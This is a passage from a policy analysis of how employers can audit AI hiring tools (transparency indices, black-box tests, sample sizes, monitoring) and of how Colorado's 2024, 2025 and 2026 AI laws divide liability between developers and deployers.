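Laboratories were fairly open about what a customer may do with a model but much less so about how it might fail. Only four of the 13 laboratories tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or questions the model had already seen.

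The average had been 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and many of the others had become stricter, so comparing the two years' scores exaggerates any growth in secrecy. The companies did become less cooperative, though. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's own summary, 30% of the companies the centre contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The index measures only what companies publish, and large customers may learn more in private. It scored the models that were current in May 2025, and the companies have since replaced most of them.

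The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions than consumers because they take on some of the model's risk. This is plausible, but only four of the scored companies sell mainly to businesses, and the fourth, Amazon, scored below the average.

### Putting questions to the vendor

A conversation is more useful than a form because the buyer can follow up on a vague answer. One vendor in the FactSheet study wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". A buyer given that answer could describe its own use and ask again. Another vendor said it managed bias through mandatory human review. A buyer could ask who reviews the results and how often they change one. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026) advises hospitals to ask for error rates tied to specific harms before they buy a tool, make those rates a condition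 of the contract and check them again during a trial.

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) reports what outside assessors found when a municipality had them examine a recruitment tool it was considering. The assessors read the vendor's documents, watched a demonstration, and interviewed two of the vendor's representatives and two municipal employees who had encountered the tool as job candidates elsewhere.

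A chatbot asked candidates questions and recorded their answers. Separate models then scored each answer, and the tool ranked candidates by their total scores. In some cases outsourced human assessors did the scoring instead, but the recruiter's screen did not show which scores came from a person.

This made the vendor's bias tests less informative. The tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in the most-used scoring models, each of which saw a single answer. They did not properly cover the human assessors, who read the whole interview and so had more cues to a candidate's background. An employer that had seen only the test results could easily have assumed that they applied to every score.

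Brännström co-owns the auditing firm, so the paper's praise for its own method calls for some caution, but the finding about the hidden human scorers does not depend on the method. The vendor cooperated fully, but many vendors would not open their files to one small customer, and few small employers could pay for such an assessment.

### Testing through the interface

An employer can test a tool without the vendor's explanations by sending it invented applications. The most useful design is a paired test, in which the employer submits the same CV twice and changes only the name. The audit of fourteen language models described earlier used this method. Because the two CVs are otherwise identical, differences in skill and experience cannot obscure the result, and even a small employer can run the test.

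*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least black-box access for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of model and shows how the system behaves, while a document may describe an older version or a different setting.

Casper and colleagues considered such tests useful but too weak on their own. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can miss rare failures. Suppose an employer runs 300 varied applications and finds no serious error. With 95% confidence, it can conclude only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1% (a common rule of thumb divides three by the number of tests). If 20,000 people apply in a year, the tool could still misjudge about 200 of them.

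A deployer using black-box tests cannot tell which part of a system caused an error. If a strong CV gets a low score, for example, the employer cannot tell whether the parser misread a date or the model undervalued the experience. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the system to pass it without correcting the underlying fault.

Many of the uses Casper and colleagues saw for white-box access, such as finding hidden abilities or inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, matter more for the most powerful models than for CV scoring. An employer would probably learn more from the vendor's internal test results than from the weights, which few employers could analyse. For auditors who do need the weights, Casper and colleagues proposed protecting trade secrets by letting the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy it.

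*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside testers of the leading models still often get only black-box access, and only if the developer agrees. The exceptions include American and British government institutes and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. An employer with fifty staff can hardly expect better terms than most outside testers get.

A vendor's terms of service can restrict even black-box testing, for example by forbidding automated queries or reverse engineering. Some software licences have barred customers from publishing performance tests since the 1980s. Some of these restrictions are legitimate, since a competitor could use the same queries to copy a product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that limits on the number of queries may also prevent testers from getting statistically significant results.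 An employer that wants to test is in the best position to ask for permission before it signs the contract.

### Testing on its own applicants

Testing a hiring tool on invented CVs does not show how it treats the people who actually apply. To learn that, an employer needs local validation, which means testing the tool on the employer's own data and population. Some hospitals do this with clinical AI. The main obstacle is that it requires many applicants.

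Suppose an employer wants to know whether its tool selects women at four fifths of the rate for men, the borderline under the four-fifths rule. The usual formula for the number of applicants needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two selection rates. The term $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm when the true rates are equal. The term $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Their sum squared is about 7.85.

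If the tool selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the employer needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02², or about 3,210 applicants of each sex, to detect the gap. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the employer needs 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10², or about 385. Women's selection rate is 80% of men's in both cases, but the gap is two percentage points in the first and ten in the second, and the required number rises with the inverse square of the gap. At a given ratio, employers whose tools reject more applicants therefore need more data.

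The employer in the earlier example selected 20% of its 500 men and 13.6% of its 500 women at its threshold of 70. Detecting that gap takes about 530 of each, so the employer had nearly enough people. A firm with 100 of each and rates of 10% and 8% would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the gap, so failing to find one would be almost no evidence that the rates were equal. The formula also covers only whether the two rates differ. Showing that their ratio is below 80% takes far more data when the true ratio is only slightly lower.

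A vendor could solve the problem by pooling its customers' data. Thirty-three firms with 100 men and 100 women each would be enough for the harder test, and New York City's rules on bias audits allow some pooling. But pooling can hide a fault. Suppose two employers have identical sets of scores from 500 male and 500 female applicants, but one uses a threshold of 50 and the other uses 70. On the earlier figures, 500 of the 1,000 men and 428 of the 1,000 women pass, a ratio of 86%. The vendor's report would look acceptable even though women at the second employer pass at 68% of the men's rate. To detect this, the vendor would have to analyse each threshold separately or compare men's and women's scores directly.

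The vendor would also need to know each applicant's sex or ethnicity and have a right to the data, which Workday lacked in the Mobley case. Vendors could write such a right into their contracts, subject to privacy law.

### Monitoring the tool in use

Once the tool is running, an employer can record who passes at the threshold it actually uses, how often recruiters overrule a score, and what applicants complain about, all without access to the model.

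The employer cannot easily tell whether the model has changed. All 13 companies in the transparency index published a change log, but six of them, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not publish a versioning protocol, which explains how a developer numbers, updates and retires its models. So a developer's update can reach the vendor's product without the employer hearing of it. This may matter a great deal, because language models differ in the direction of their bias as well as its size.

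Updates also make the sample-size problem worse. An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a month would need 32 months to collect enough for the harder test. By then the vendor would probably have changed the model, and the early data would come from a version no longer in use. An easier check is to keep a few hundred old applications and score them again every month. If the scores move, something has changed, though the employer will have to ask the vendor what it was.

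Monitoring also misses the people whom the tool wrongly rejects. The employer learns how its recruits perform but not how the rejected applicants would have done, unless it interviews a random sample of them, which few employers will want to pay for.

Good records matter most after something goes wrong. As *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* points out, a regulator investigating an incident usually has only black-box access and depends on other parties for anything more. If neither an employer nor its vendor kept a hiring tool's scores and version number, nobody may be able to reconstruct why the tool rejected an applicant.

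### What only the deployer can see

Developers also have incomplete information about how their products are used. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the transparency index, both said they lacked information from deployers about how much customers used their models and for what. Even a vendor that has tested its tool carefully does not know who will apply to a particular employer, what threshold the employer will set, or whether recruiters there will read the CVs.

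Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of adding the same tool to the municipality's recruitment of large numbers of staff. In the first, the tool screened out unsuitable candidates, then the municipality discarded the scores and recruiters judged everyone else as before. In the second, recruiters saw the tool's scores beside their own, with no rule for reconciling the two. In the third, the tool replaced the video interviews and drew up the shortlist, which left recruiters with little basis for disagreeing with it.

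The vendor described its product as support for recruiters, who would make the decisions. That description could be accurate in the first case and largely false in the third, and only the municipality could know which case applied. The vendor was partly responsible for the danger, though, because it gave recruiters no way to edit a score, which made accepting the ranking much less work than challenging it.

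Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know about a risk. The supplier may keep the information confidential, the supplier may not have noticed the risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' components work together. Better documents would help with confidential information, but a risk that arises from combined components may appear only once the system is in use, when the deployer is best placed to notice it.

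Not knowing the training data is a reasonable defence against only some of a deployer's duties. A small employer cannot run a statistical test that needs 3,210 men and 3,210 women, and its trade association could fairly object to a law that required one. But any employer can record the threshold it sets, count its rejections and note how often a recruiter overrules the tool. It could also send those figures to the vendor, which could run the larger test.

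Vendors may be reluctant to accept them. A vendor that pools its customers' results may find that its tool disadvantages women at high thresholds, and it could then no longer call that harm unforeseeable. A duty of care therefore gives the vendor a reason not to look, unless the law also requires it to test.

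## Shared liability: Colorado's 2024 law and the failed deal of 2025

Colorado's SB 24-205, which the legislature passed in May 2024, was the first American state law to regulate how organisations use AI across many sectors. It gave developers and deployers separate duties. In August 2025 its sponsors tried to make the two share liability, and technology companies, employers, schools and consumer groups spent five days arguing over who should pay when a deployer's use of a developer's system breaks the law.

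### The duties in the 2024 act

The act covered AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. It required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, age, sex or disability, that the use of an AI system makes more likely. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205 Senate Floor Amendment* set out these duties in largely the form that became law.

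| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Against known or foreseeable discrimination arising from the system's intended and contracted uses | Against any known or foreseeable discrimination |
| Documents | Describe the intended uses, training data, known limits and bias tests to deployers, and explain how to monitor the system | Run a risk management programme; write an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system |
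| Public statement | List its high-risk systems and explain how it manages their risks | Publish a similar statement about the systems it uses |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Tell them before the decision; after a refusal, give reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal |
| Reports of discrimination | Tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days | Tell the attorney general within 90 days |

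If the employer in the hiring example had used the scoring tool in a way the vendor neither intended nor contracted for, only the employer would have breached its duty of care.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines that The Colorado Sun (2025) put at up to $20,000 per violation. A company that had met all its duties under the act could expect a court to presume it had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The act also weakened the documents it required by letting developers withhold trade secrets and by limiting a deployer's impact assessment to what the deployer reasonably knew or could obtain. An employer whose vendor refused to explain its tool could therefore have complied with a nearly empty assessment.

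The law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from having a risk programme, an impact assessment and a public statement if they kept to the developer's intended uses, did not train the system on their own data, and passed on to consumers any impact assessment the developer had supplied. They still had to take reasonable care, notify consumers, give reasons for decisions and allow appeals. An employer with 60 full-time employees had the same kinds of duty as a hospital chain.

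### Two years of objections

The strongest opposition came after the act had passed. In *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* (Andrews, 2025), the privacy lawyer David Stauss recalled that critics had at first called the bill too friendly to business. Start-ups and venture capital investors then argued almost immediately that it would hurt innovation. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations".

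In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's main author, published a letter promising to revise it. They proposed, among other changes, to concentrate regulation on developers and to spare smaller companies that use AI inside software they have bought, and said they were willing to delay enforcement. They had thus conceded much of the small deployers' case more than eighteen months before the act's start date of 1 February 2026.

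Deployers mostly complained about cost. The leader of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce said small businesses could not afford the rules (Colorado Politics, 2025). The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked legislators to delay the act because they feared it would drive away employers and cost millions of dollars to implement, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025). Organisations of school boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February. Polis estimated that state agencies alone would spend nearly $5 million a year.

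Rodriguez tried to answer some of these complaints with SB 25-318, which he introduced on 28 April 2025. According to Colorado Capitol Watch's summary, the bill would have eased the duties on some smaller employers that used AI only for hiring, and postponed enforcement until January 2027. It would also have narrowed the right to appeal and dropped the duty to report risks proactively.

Neither businesses nor unions were satisfied with the bill. TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reported that TechNet still found the phrase "substantial factor" too vague and thought seven days was too short to correct a violation. TechNet and the Colorado Bankers Association both wanted an exemption for software that detects fraud. A lobbyist for the AFL-CIO, the union federation, testified that labour groups had already given business 90% of what it wanted.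 Stauss thought the bill failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for how customers use a model after its release.

In May, Rodriguez asked a Senate committee to kill his own bill, and the 2024 act remained unchanged. Representative Brianna Titone, the act's House sponsor, then used a filibuster to block a last attempt to delay it.

### Four bills and 150 lobbyists

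Polis called legislators back on 21 August 2025, mainly to close a $783 million budget gap. His proclamation, printed in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), also asked them to make the AI act simpler and cheaper to implement.

Legislators brought four bills. Rodriguez and Titone's SB 4 would have replaced the 2024 act with a shorter law based on disclosure and joint liability. HB 1008, from a bipartisan group, would have relied mainly on existing civil rights and consumer protection law. Its backers included the Colorado Independent AI Coalition and Ibotta, a Denver shopping-app company, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). One Republican bill would have repealed the act. The other would have limited the rules to decisions about employment and public safety, according to Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025). This bill also offered deployers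 the widest exemption of the four. Route Fifty's *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected* (2025) reported that the exemption would have covered towns of under 100,000 people, as well as any business that employed fewer than 250 people or took in under $5 million a year.

Many accounts of the session mention 150 lobbyists, a figure from an Axios Denver analysis of state records. The analysis, quoted in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*, found that more than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill. Amazon, large health care companies and a coalition of technology executives each hired several. Bzdek's newspaper column *The big winner of the special session* (2025) attributed all 150 to the technology industry and noted that they outnumbered the state's 100 legislators. That overstates the industry's share, since the health care companies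 are deployers. The total may also include lobbyists for unions and consumer groups, which also tried to shape the bill.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 45 witnesses at the bill's first hearing. Twenty-six supported the bill, fourteen wanted amendments, three opposed it and two were neutral. The supporters included the AFL-CIO, the ACLU, AARP (which represents older Americans), Consumer Reports and several individuals. None of the 26 testified on behalf of an employer, a bank, a hospital or a school.

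### How the liability clause changed

The bill's successive texts show that joint liability did not originate in the amendment Rodriguez offered on the evening of Sunday, 24 August, although some reports date it to then. TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* blamed the backlash on a Sunday amendment that "would have created" joint liability. The Colorado Chamber's *ACTION ALERT* (2025), which asked members to lobby their senators, also presented joint liability as a new amendment.

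| Version | Joint liability | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, Thursday 21 August | Yes | A safe harbour (conditions under which it escapes joint liability) for misuse by the deployer |
| After the first committee, the same day | Yes, in the same words | The same, plus an exemption for developers that release every component openly |
| Floor amendment, Sunday 24 August | Yes, if the case met any one of three conditions | No safe harbour, but a right to recover the other party's share |
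| Passed by the Senate, Monday 25 August | No | None needed |

From the start, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* made a developer and deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the AI system "facilitated", and it set aside Colorado's ordinary rule for allocating fault. To avoid this liability, a developer had to prove that the violation resulted from the deployer's misuse, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically ruled it out in its disclosures.

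TSS Colorado's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* gives the terms of the Sunday amendment. The developer would share liability if the deployer had used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or could reasonably anticipate, or if the deployer's own data and judgment had not materially altered the output. A court would set each company's percentage, and a company that paid more than its share could recover the excess from the other. The Senate adopted the amendment, but Rodriguez withdrew it the same night to keep negotiating.

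Suppose the vendor has tested its tool at a threshold of 50 and its disclosures forbid any higher setting, but the employer raises it to 70 and rejects too many women. Under the introduced bill, the vendor would have had a good chance of escaping liability, particularly if its software also blocked the change. Under the Sunday amendment it probably would not have escaped, because the employer was still using the tool to screen applicants, the use the vendor had advertised.

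Developers' witnesses had already argued against joint liability on Thursday, when the safe harbour was still in the bill. Rodriguez made the dispute worse by removing the safe harbour on Sunday, but restoring the old wording would probably not have ended the dispute.

### The argument over joint liability

Adams Price, who chaired the board of the Colorado Technology Association, told the committee that a developer has no relationship with the consumer and cannot see how a customer is using its system. The Chamber added that developers lack the data to tell whether an employment decision is discriminatory. Rachel Beck of the Chamber's foundation said developers and deployers both wanted to be responsible for the parts they control. She said developers cannot control how customers customise a system, and deployers do not design the underlying framework.

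Business groups also warned that employers might hand decisions to software vendors to avoid responsibility for discrimination. This is a weak objection to joint liability, because the employer would still be liable for the full amount. It would be a stronger objection to a law that made only the developer pay.

Rodriguez replied that deployers may not know everything about the systems they buy. Without shared liability, he said, people would sue the deployer even when the developer's system had caused the bias. He asked Price whether a developer should be liable if its system caused harm when a customer used it unmodified and as intended. Price answered that someone should be liable, but not both companies.

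Price's answer leaves the deployer paying for faults in software it could not examine, if only one company can be liable and developers are excluded because they have no contact with consumers. That lack of contact also depends partly on contracts. A developer that expected to share the damages could require its customers to report their selection rates and complaints, or limit the settings they may use. The argument about control is stronger, at least when a deployer ignores the developer's instructions. The safe harbour dealt with that case reasonably well, though it put the burden of proof on the developer.

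The Chamber's main example was a company that is 5% at fault and has to pay 100% of the damages. Suppose the rejected applicant lost $100,000 and a court puts 5% of the blame on the employer and 95% on the vendor. If the employer pays first, it can recover $95,000 from the vendor, and it loses the full amount only if the vendor cannot pay. But the Chamber was defending a system that, by its own account, holds employers responsible for hiring decisions. If the applicant could sue only the employer, the employer would already owe the full $100,000, whereas joint liability would have let it share the cost with the vendor.

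A solvent vendor with a small share of the blame had more to lose. If the vendor were 5% at fault and its customer went bankrupt, the vendor would owe the applicant the full amount. Many of a vendor's customers are small firms, so this could happen fairly often.

The clause did create a new risk for some deployers, which might have to pay for a supplier's violation even if they had acted lawfully themselves. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer of the governor's technology office, testified that it could create "substantial legal liability" for the state if a vendor misused an AI system. A state government is an attractive defendant because it has the money to pay.

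### The Sunday agreement and its collapse

By Sunday, SB 4 had been stuck in the Senate Appropriations Committee for three days. According to KUNC's *Democrats are finalizing deal on tweaks* (2025), Rodriguez had the committee's membership changed, which increased the Democratic majority from 4–3 to 5–2 and removed a Democrat who appeared to oppose the bill. The committee then passed the bill 4–3. Rodriguez also offered to delay the start of the new rules from February to May 2026.

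That night leading Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal, but they did not publish it. Alamosa Citizen later reported that the deal would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. Representatives of the largest technology companies told reporters that legislators had left them out of the discussions.

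The deal had collapsed by Monday morning, mainly over liability. Rodriguez replaced the entire text of SB 4 with a provision delaying the 2024 act until 30 June 2026. Titone removed her name from the bill in protest. The delay passed both chambers easily, and Polis signed it on 28 August.

Technology companies could refuse the deal because, if the talks failed, the most likely result was a delay with no joint liability, which suited developers better than the compromise. On Friday the sponsors of HB 1008 had removed everything from their bill except a delay until October 2026, and the bill passed a preliminary House vote on Sunday night.

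### Who had agreed

On Monday Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had come together, and that "big tech" had rejected the bill because of the liability. The evidence supports some of this.

Unions and consumer groups backed the bill, as their testimony shows. Large technology companies opposed the deal, and the Business Software Alliance said publicly that the deal "fell short". Titone gave the same explanation as Rodriguez, that technology companies had treated liability as unacceptable. But the industry may not have been united, since The Colorado Sun reported that some in the technology industry were part of the tentative agreement.

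The claim that business had agreed is much weaker. Rodriguez named no business group that had done so. The Chamber had negotiated alongside TechNet and the Colorado Technology Association, but on Monday it urged its members to oppose SB 4 and any amendment that moved liability onto developers. Its president, Loren Furman, later thanked Rodriguez for delaying the act and not "pushing bad policy". The Chamber might have accepted a framework on Sunday and objected once it saw a liability clause, but no public document shows that it did.

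Furman had admitted before the session that her members disagreed about what a business-friendly bill would look like. Sharing liability would have helped members that buy hiring software and hurt members that sell it, so the Chamber, like its Californian counterpart, found it easier to support a delay.

The claim about educators is doubtful too. The Colorado Association of School Executives asked for amendments on Thursday, schools supported HB 1008, and the organisations of school boards and executives praised the delay. Rodriguez may have meant teachers, but he did not name a group. School administrators stood to gain from SB 4, which would have moved part of the work from schools to their suppliers and added another party to pay damages. The version that the Colorado General Assembly published after the first committee also let public bodies meet some disclosure duties through open-records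 requests. But joint liability would help a district only after someone sued it, while a delay saved it money immediately.

The same committee amendments exempted some bank anti-fraud tools and let banks combine several notices into one. The Colorado Bankers Association, whose complaint about fraud tools had gone unanswered in the spring, took a neutral position on SB 4. Its testimony preceded the amendments, so the concessions may have been part of an understanding or an attempt to keep banks from opposing the bill.

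State agencies had less reason to like SB 4, since they would have needed money to comply even with its lighter rules. Sunday's committee amendments set aside about $2.7 million for the technology office, the courts and two other departments in that fiscal year alone. Legislators also exempted certain probation tools.

Hospitals' position is the hardest to determine. Health care companies hired lobbyists, but none testified at the first hearing, and the Axios count does not show what they asked for.

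Deployers did not join consumer groups in a public campaign against developers, although several wanted developers to do more of the work. The groups that spoke for deployers preferred a delay to a law that would also have bound deployers.

Axios' *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025) described the outcome as a win for large technology companies, but Simon argued that they had won only a four-month delay, since every duty in the 2024 act survived and its sponsors had already offered three months. In 2026 the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189, which grew out of a working group that Polis had convened.

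## Divided fault and exemptions: Colorado's 2026 law

In August 2025 Colorado's legislators settled for a delay that gave them until 30 June 2026 to replace the 2024 act. Governor Polis convened a working group from technology companies, other businesses, unions and the legal profession, and in March 2026 the group unanimously backed a draft bill, which became SB 26-189. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new act divides fault for discrimination between developers and deployers, whereas the failed deal of 2025 would have made them jointly liable. It also drops most of the duties meant to prevent discrimination.

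### How the sides came to agree

Little is public about how the Colorado AI Policy Work Group bargained over its draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). The draft's version name is KILO, the eleventh letter of the radio alphabet, so there were probably ten earlier drafts. KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that the resulting bill went through the Capitol in less than two weeks with few changes.

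The law's terms suggest a trade. Developers avoided the joint liability that had sunk the 2025 deal. Deployers were freed from the yearly paperwork they had complained about since 2024, and won a ban on contracts that would make them pay for a vendor's discrimination. Unions and consumer groups gave up the preventive duties but gained a provision stating that developers may be liable under state discrimination law. The reactions fit this inference. Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO, speaking for a coalition of labour and consumer groups, welcomed "a path to hold developers accountable". The head of the Colorado Technology Association, which had fought joint liability, called the bill a more balanced path forward.

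Failure would also have had worse consequences than in 2025, when the collapse of the talks led to a delay that suited most businesses. By May 2026 the 2024 act was weeks from taking effect. A business that disliked the new bill had to compare it with a stricter law that had already passed, while opponents of California's AB 1018 could let that bill fail. Some legislators who wanted more regulation made a similar comparison. Representative Javier Mabrey told the House that the bill did nowhere near enough, but voted for it because some regulation was better than none.

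### The xAI lawsuit

A federal lawsuit added to the pressure. AI CERTs' *Colorado's SB 26-189 Sparks Major ADMT Regulatory Shift* reports that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 9 April 2026 and that the US Justice Department, which already had a task force for challenging state AI laws, intervened weeks later.

The suit could not have caused the working group's agreement, because the group had published its draft the month before. The suit may have sped up the vote, since keeping the 2024 act would have meant defending it in court.

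Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote that the suit challenged the 2024 act and that enforcement was suspended. The suspension may have mattered more than it seems. Most accounts describe SB 26-189 as postponing Colorado's AI rules to January 2027, but its effective-date clause also delays the repeal of the 2024 act until then. Read literally, this means the old duties came into force on 30 June 2026 and bind companies for six months, though the suspension spares companies from enforcement.

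### What the act drops and what it keeps

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output for decisions about individuals. Most duties apply once that output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The CV-scoring tool in the hiring example qualifies.

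| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Nobody |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Deployers | Nobody |
| Public statement about high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Nobody |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Nobody |
| Documents for the deployer | Developers, including a description of bias tests | Developers, with no mention of bias tests |
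| Notice before the decision | Deployers | Deployers, who may post a general notice |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of wrong data, appeal | The tool's role in the decision, correction of wrong data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Lighter rules for firms with fewer than 50 employees | Yes | No |

The law firm Davis Polk (2026) counts the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the most controversial parts of the old act. The last row of the table is more surprising, because the campaign against that act had centred on small firms. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out that Colorado's duties now apply to organisations of any size, including non-profits. Legislators made the rules light enough for a small firm and then applied them to everyone, which also removed the advantage a 49-person company had over a 60-person one.

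### What the vendor owes the employer

Section 1702 binds developers, which in the hiring example means the vendor of the scoring tool. The vendor must give each employer a general statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of its training data (as far as the vendor knows them), its known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. It must also supply what the employer reasonably needs to inform rejected applicants. It may withhold trade secrets but must tell the employer when it does.

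A vendor has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, and the act doesn't require it to look for any. If it has never compared men's and women's pass rates at a threshold of 70, it can truthfully say it knows of no problem there.

The rule on updates is better for employers, who may currently learn of a new model only when the tool's scores shift. A vendor must notify its customers within a reasonable time of any change likely to affect the tool's results, including changes to the model or default settings. Public release notes are enough if the vendor alerts each customer to them. Vendors and employers must both keep records for three years.

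The laboratory that made the underlying model will often have no duties under the act. A company stops counting as a developer once an unaffiliated firm modifies its technology in a way that changes the intended use, and the maker of a component does not count if it has no actual knowledge that a covered tool contains it. The attorney general's first draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was meant to fill this gap. A "midstream developer", such as a vendor that builds on a laboratory's language model, would have to obtain documents from the developers above it and pass them on. But a laboratory that isn't a developer under the act has no duty to write any, so the vendor may have nothing to pass on.

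### What the employer owes the applicant

Section 1704 requires the employer to tell people before it uses the tool. A prominent notice near the place where they apply is enough, so most applicants will probably see a line on a careers page.

After a rejection the employer has 30 days to send three things:

- a plain description of the decision and of the part the tool played in it;
- instructions for requesting the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data that went into it;
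- an explanation of the applicant's rights.

The employer must give the details in the second item only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". If the vendor never discloses its data sources, the employer can leave them out. Judging by its position in the text, that limit doesn't apply to the first item, so an employer with an uncooperative vendor still has to describe the tool's role. It can usually do this because it chose the threshold and decided whether anyone would read the CVs.

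Unlike the 2024 act, the 2026 act does not expressly require employers to give their reasons. An employer could arguably comply by saying, "We used an automated score and rejected applicants below 70." The August draft rules, however, required employers to state specifically the principal reasons for the outcome, including the applicant's score if it was one of them. Under those rules, an employer that could not explain how or why the tool influenced the decision was not complying with the act.

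Under that draft, an employer could not plead ignorance about a tool it had chosen to buy, so it would have a strong reason to insist on explanations before signing a contract. Customers would then put pressure on vendors that the statute does not apply directly. But a small employer might discover after the purchase that its vendor's explanations are useless, and be in breach for something only the vendor can fix. Opponents could also argue that the attorney general was using a rule to restore a duty that legislators had removed.

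Section 1705 lets rejected applicants obtain their data and correct factual errors in it, but they cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores. If the tool's parser misread the end date of a job, the applicant can have the date corrected, but cannot demand that a score of 64 be raised to 75. Applicants can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

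The definition of that review is the strictest part of the act. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and not default to that output. The workload depends on how many people ask. If an employer rejects 18,000 applicants a year and 5% of them ask for a review, it would have 900 reviews to do, or 150 hours of work at ten minutes each. A large employer would struggle to call that unreasonable. But applicants who don't read the notice and ask for a review stay rejected on the score.

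### Who pays when the tool discriminates

Under Section 1707, a developer or deployer may be liable in a state-law discrimination suit over a decision that a covered tool materially influenced. The section does not cover federal claims, which make up much of the litigation over hiring software.

It is unclear how much section 1707 adds for applicants. The act states twice elsewhere that it creates no new private right to sue. Unions read the section as giving applicants a way to sue the vendor. A vendor could answer that it only divides liability among companies that discrimination law already covered, and that an applicant must still show that the law covered the vendor.

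The court must then allocate fault between the companies. For example, it might put 70% of the fault for an applicant's $100,000 in damages on the vendor and 30% on the employer.

| Who can pay | Applicant collects under joint liability | Applicant collects under fault allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the employer | $100,000, all from the employer | $30,000 |
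| Only the vendor | $100,000, all from the vendor | $70,000 |

Fault allocation and joint liability differ only in who bears the risk of a bankruptcy. If the vendor has a one-in-ten chance of being unable to pay, the applicant loses $7,000 on average under fault allocation. Joint liability would put that expected loss on the employer, which at least chose the vendor and could have checked its finances.

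The applicant may still have a way to collect the full amount. The act creates no joint liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", and it preserves existing remedies and any separate liability under state law. An applicant could argue that an employer that makes a discriminatory hiring decision already owes all the damages, whatever its software supplier did, and that the act doesn't change this. The employer would answer that the act requires courts to divide fault in this kind of suit. The first solvent employer whose vendor is bankrupt will probably have to litigate the question. The act does prevent courts from reducing the award by assigning part of the fault to the applicant, unless existing law already allows it.

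Allocating fault will also be harder without a duty of care. To compare two companies' faults, a court needs some idea of what each should have done, and the act no longer requires either to take reasonable steps against discrimination. Courts will probably use the vendor's documents as the standard instead. The employer's share of fault should rise if it ignored a weakness the vendor disclosed, and the vendor's should rise if it knew of a weakness and left it out of the documents.

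### Off-label use and void indemnities

A developer is liable under section 1707 only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The deployer alone is liable for any other use. Unlike the 2025 safe harbour, this defence does not require the developer to have tried to prevent the misuse.

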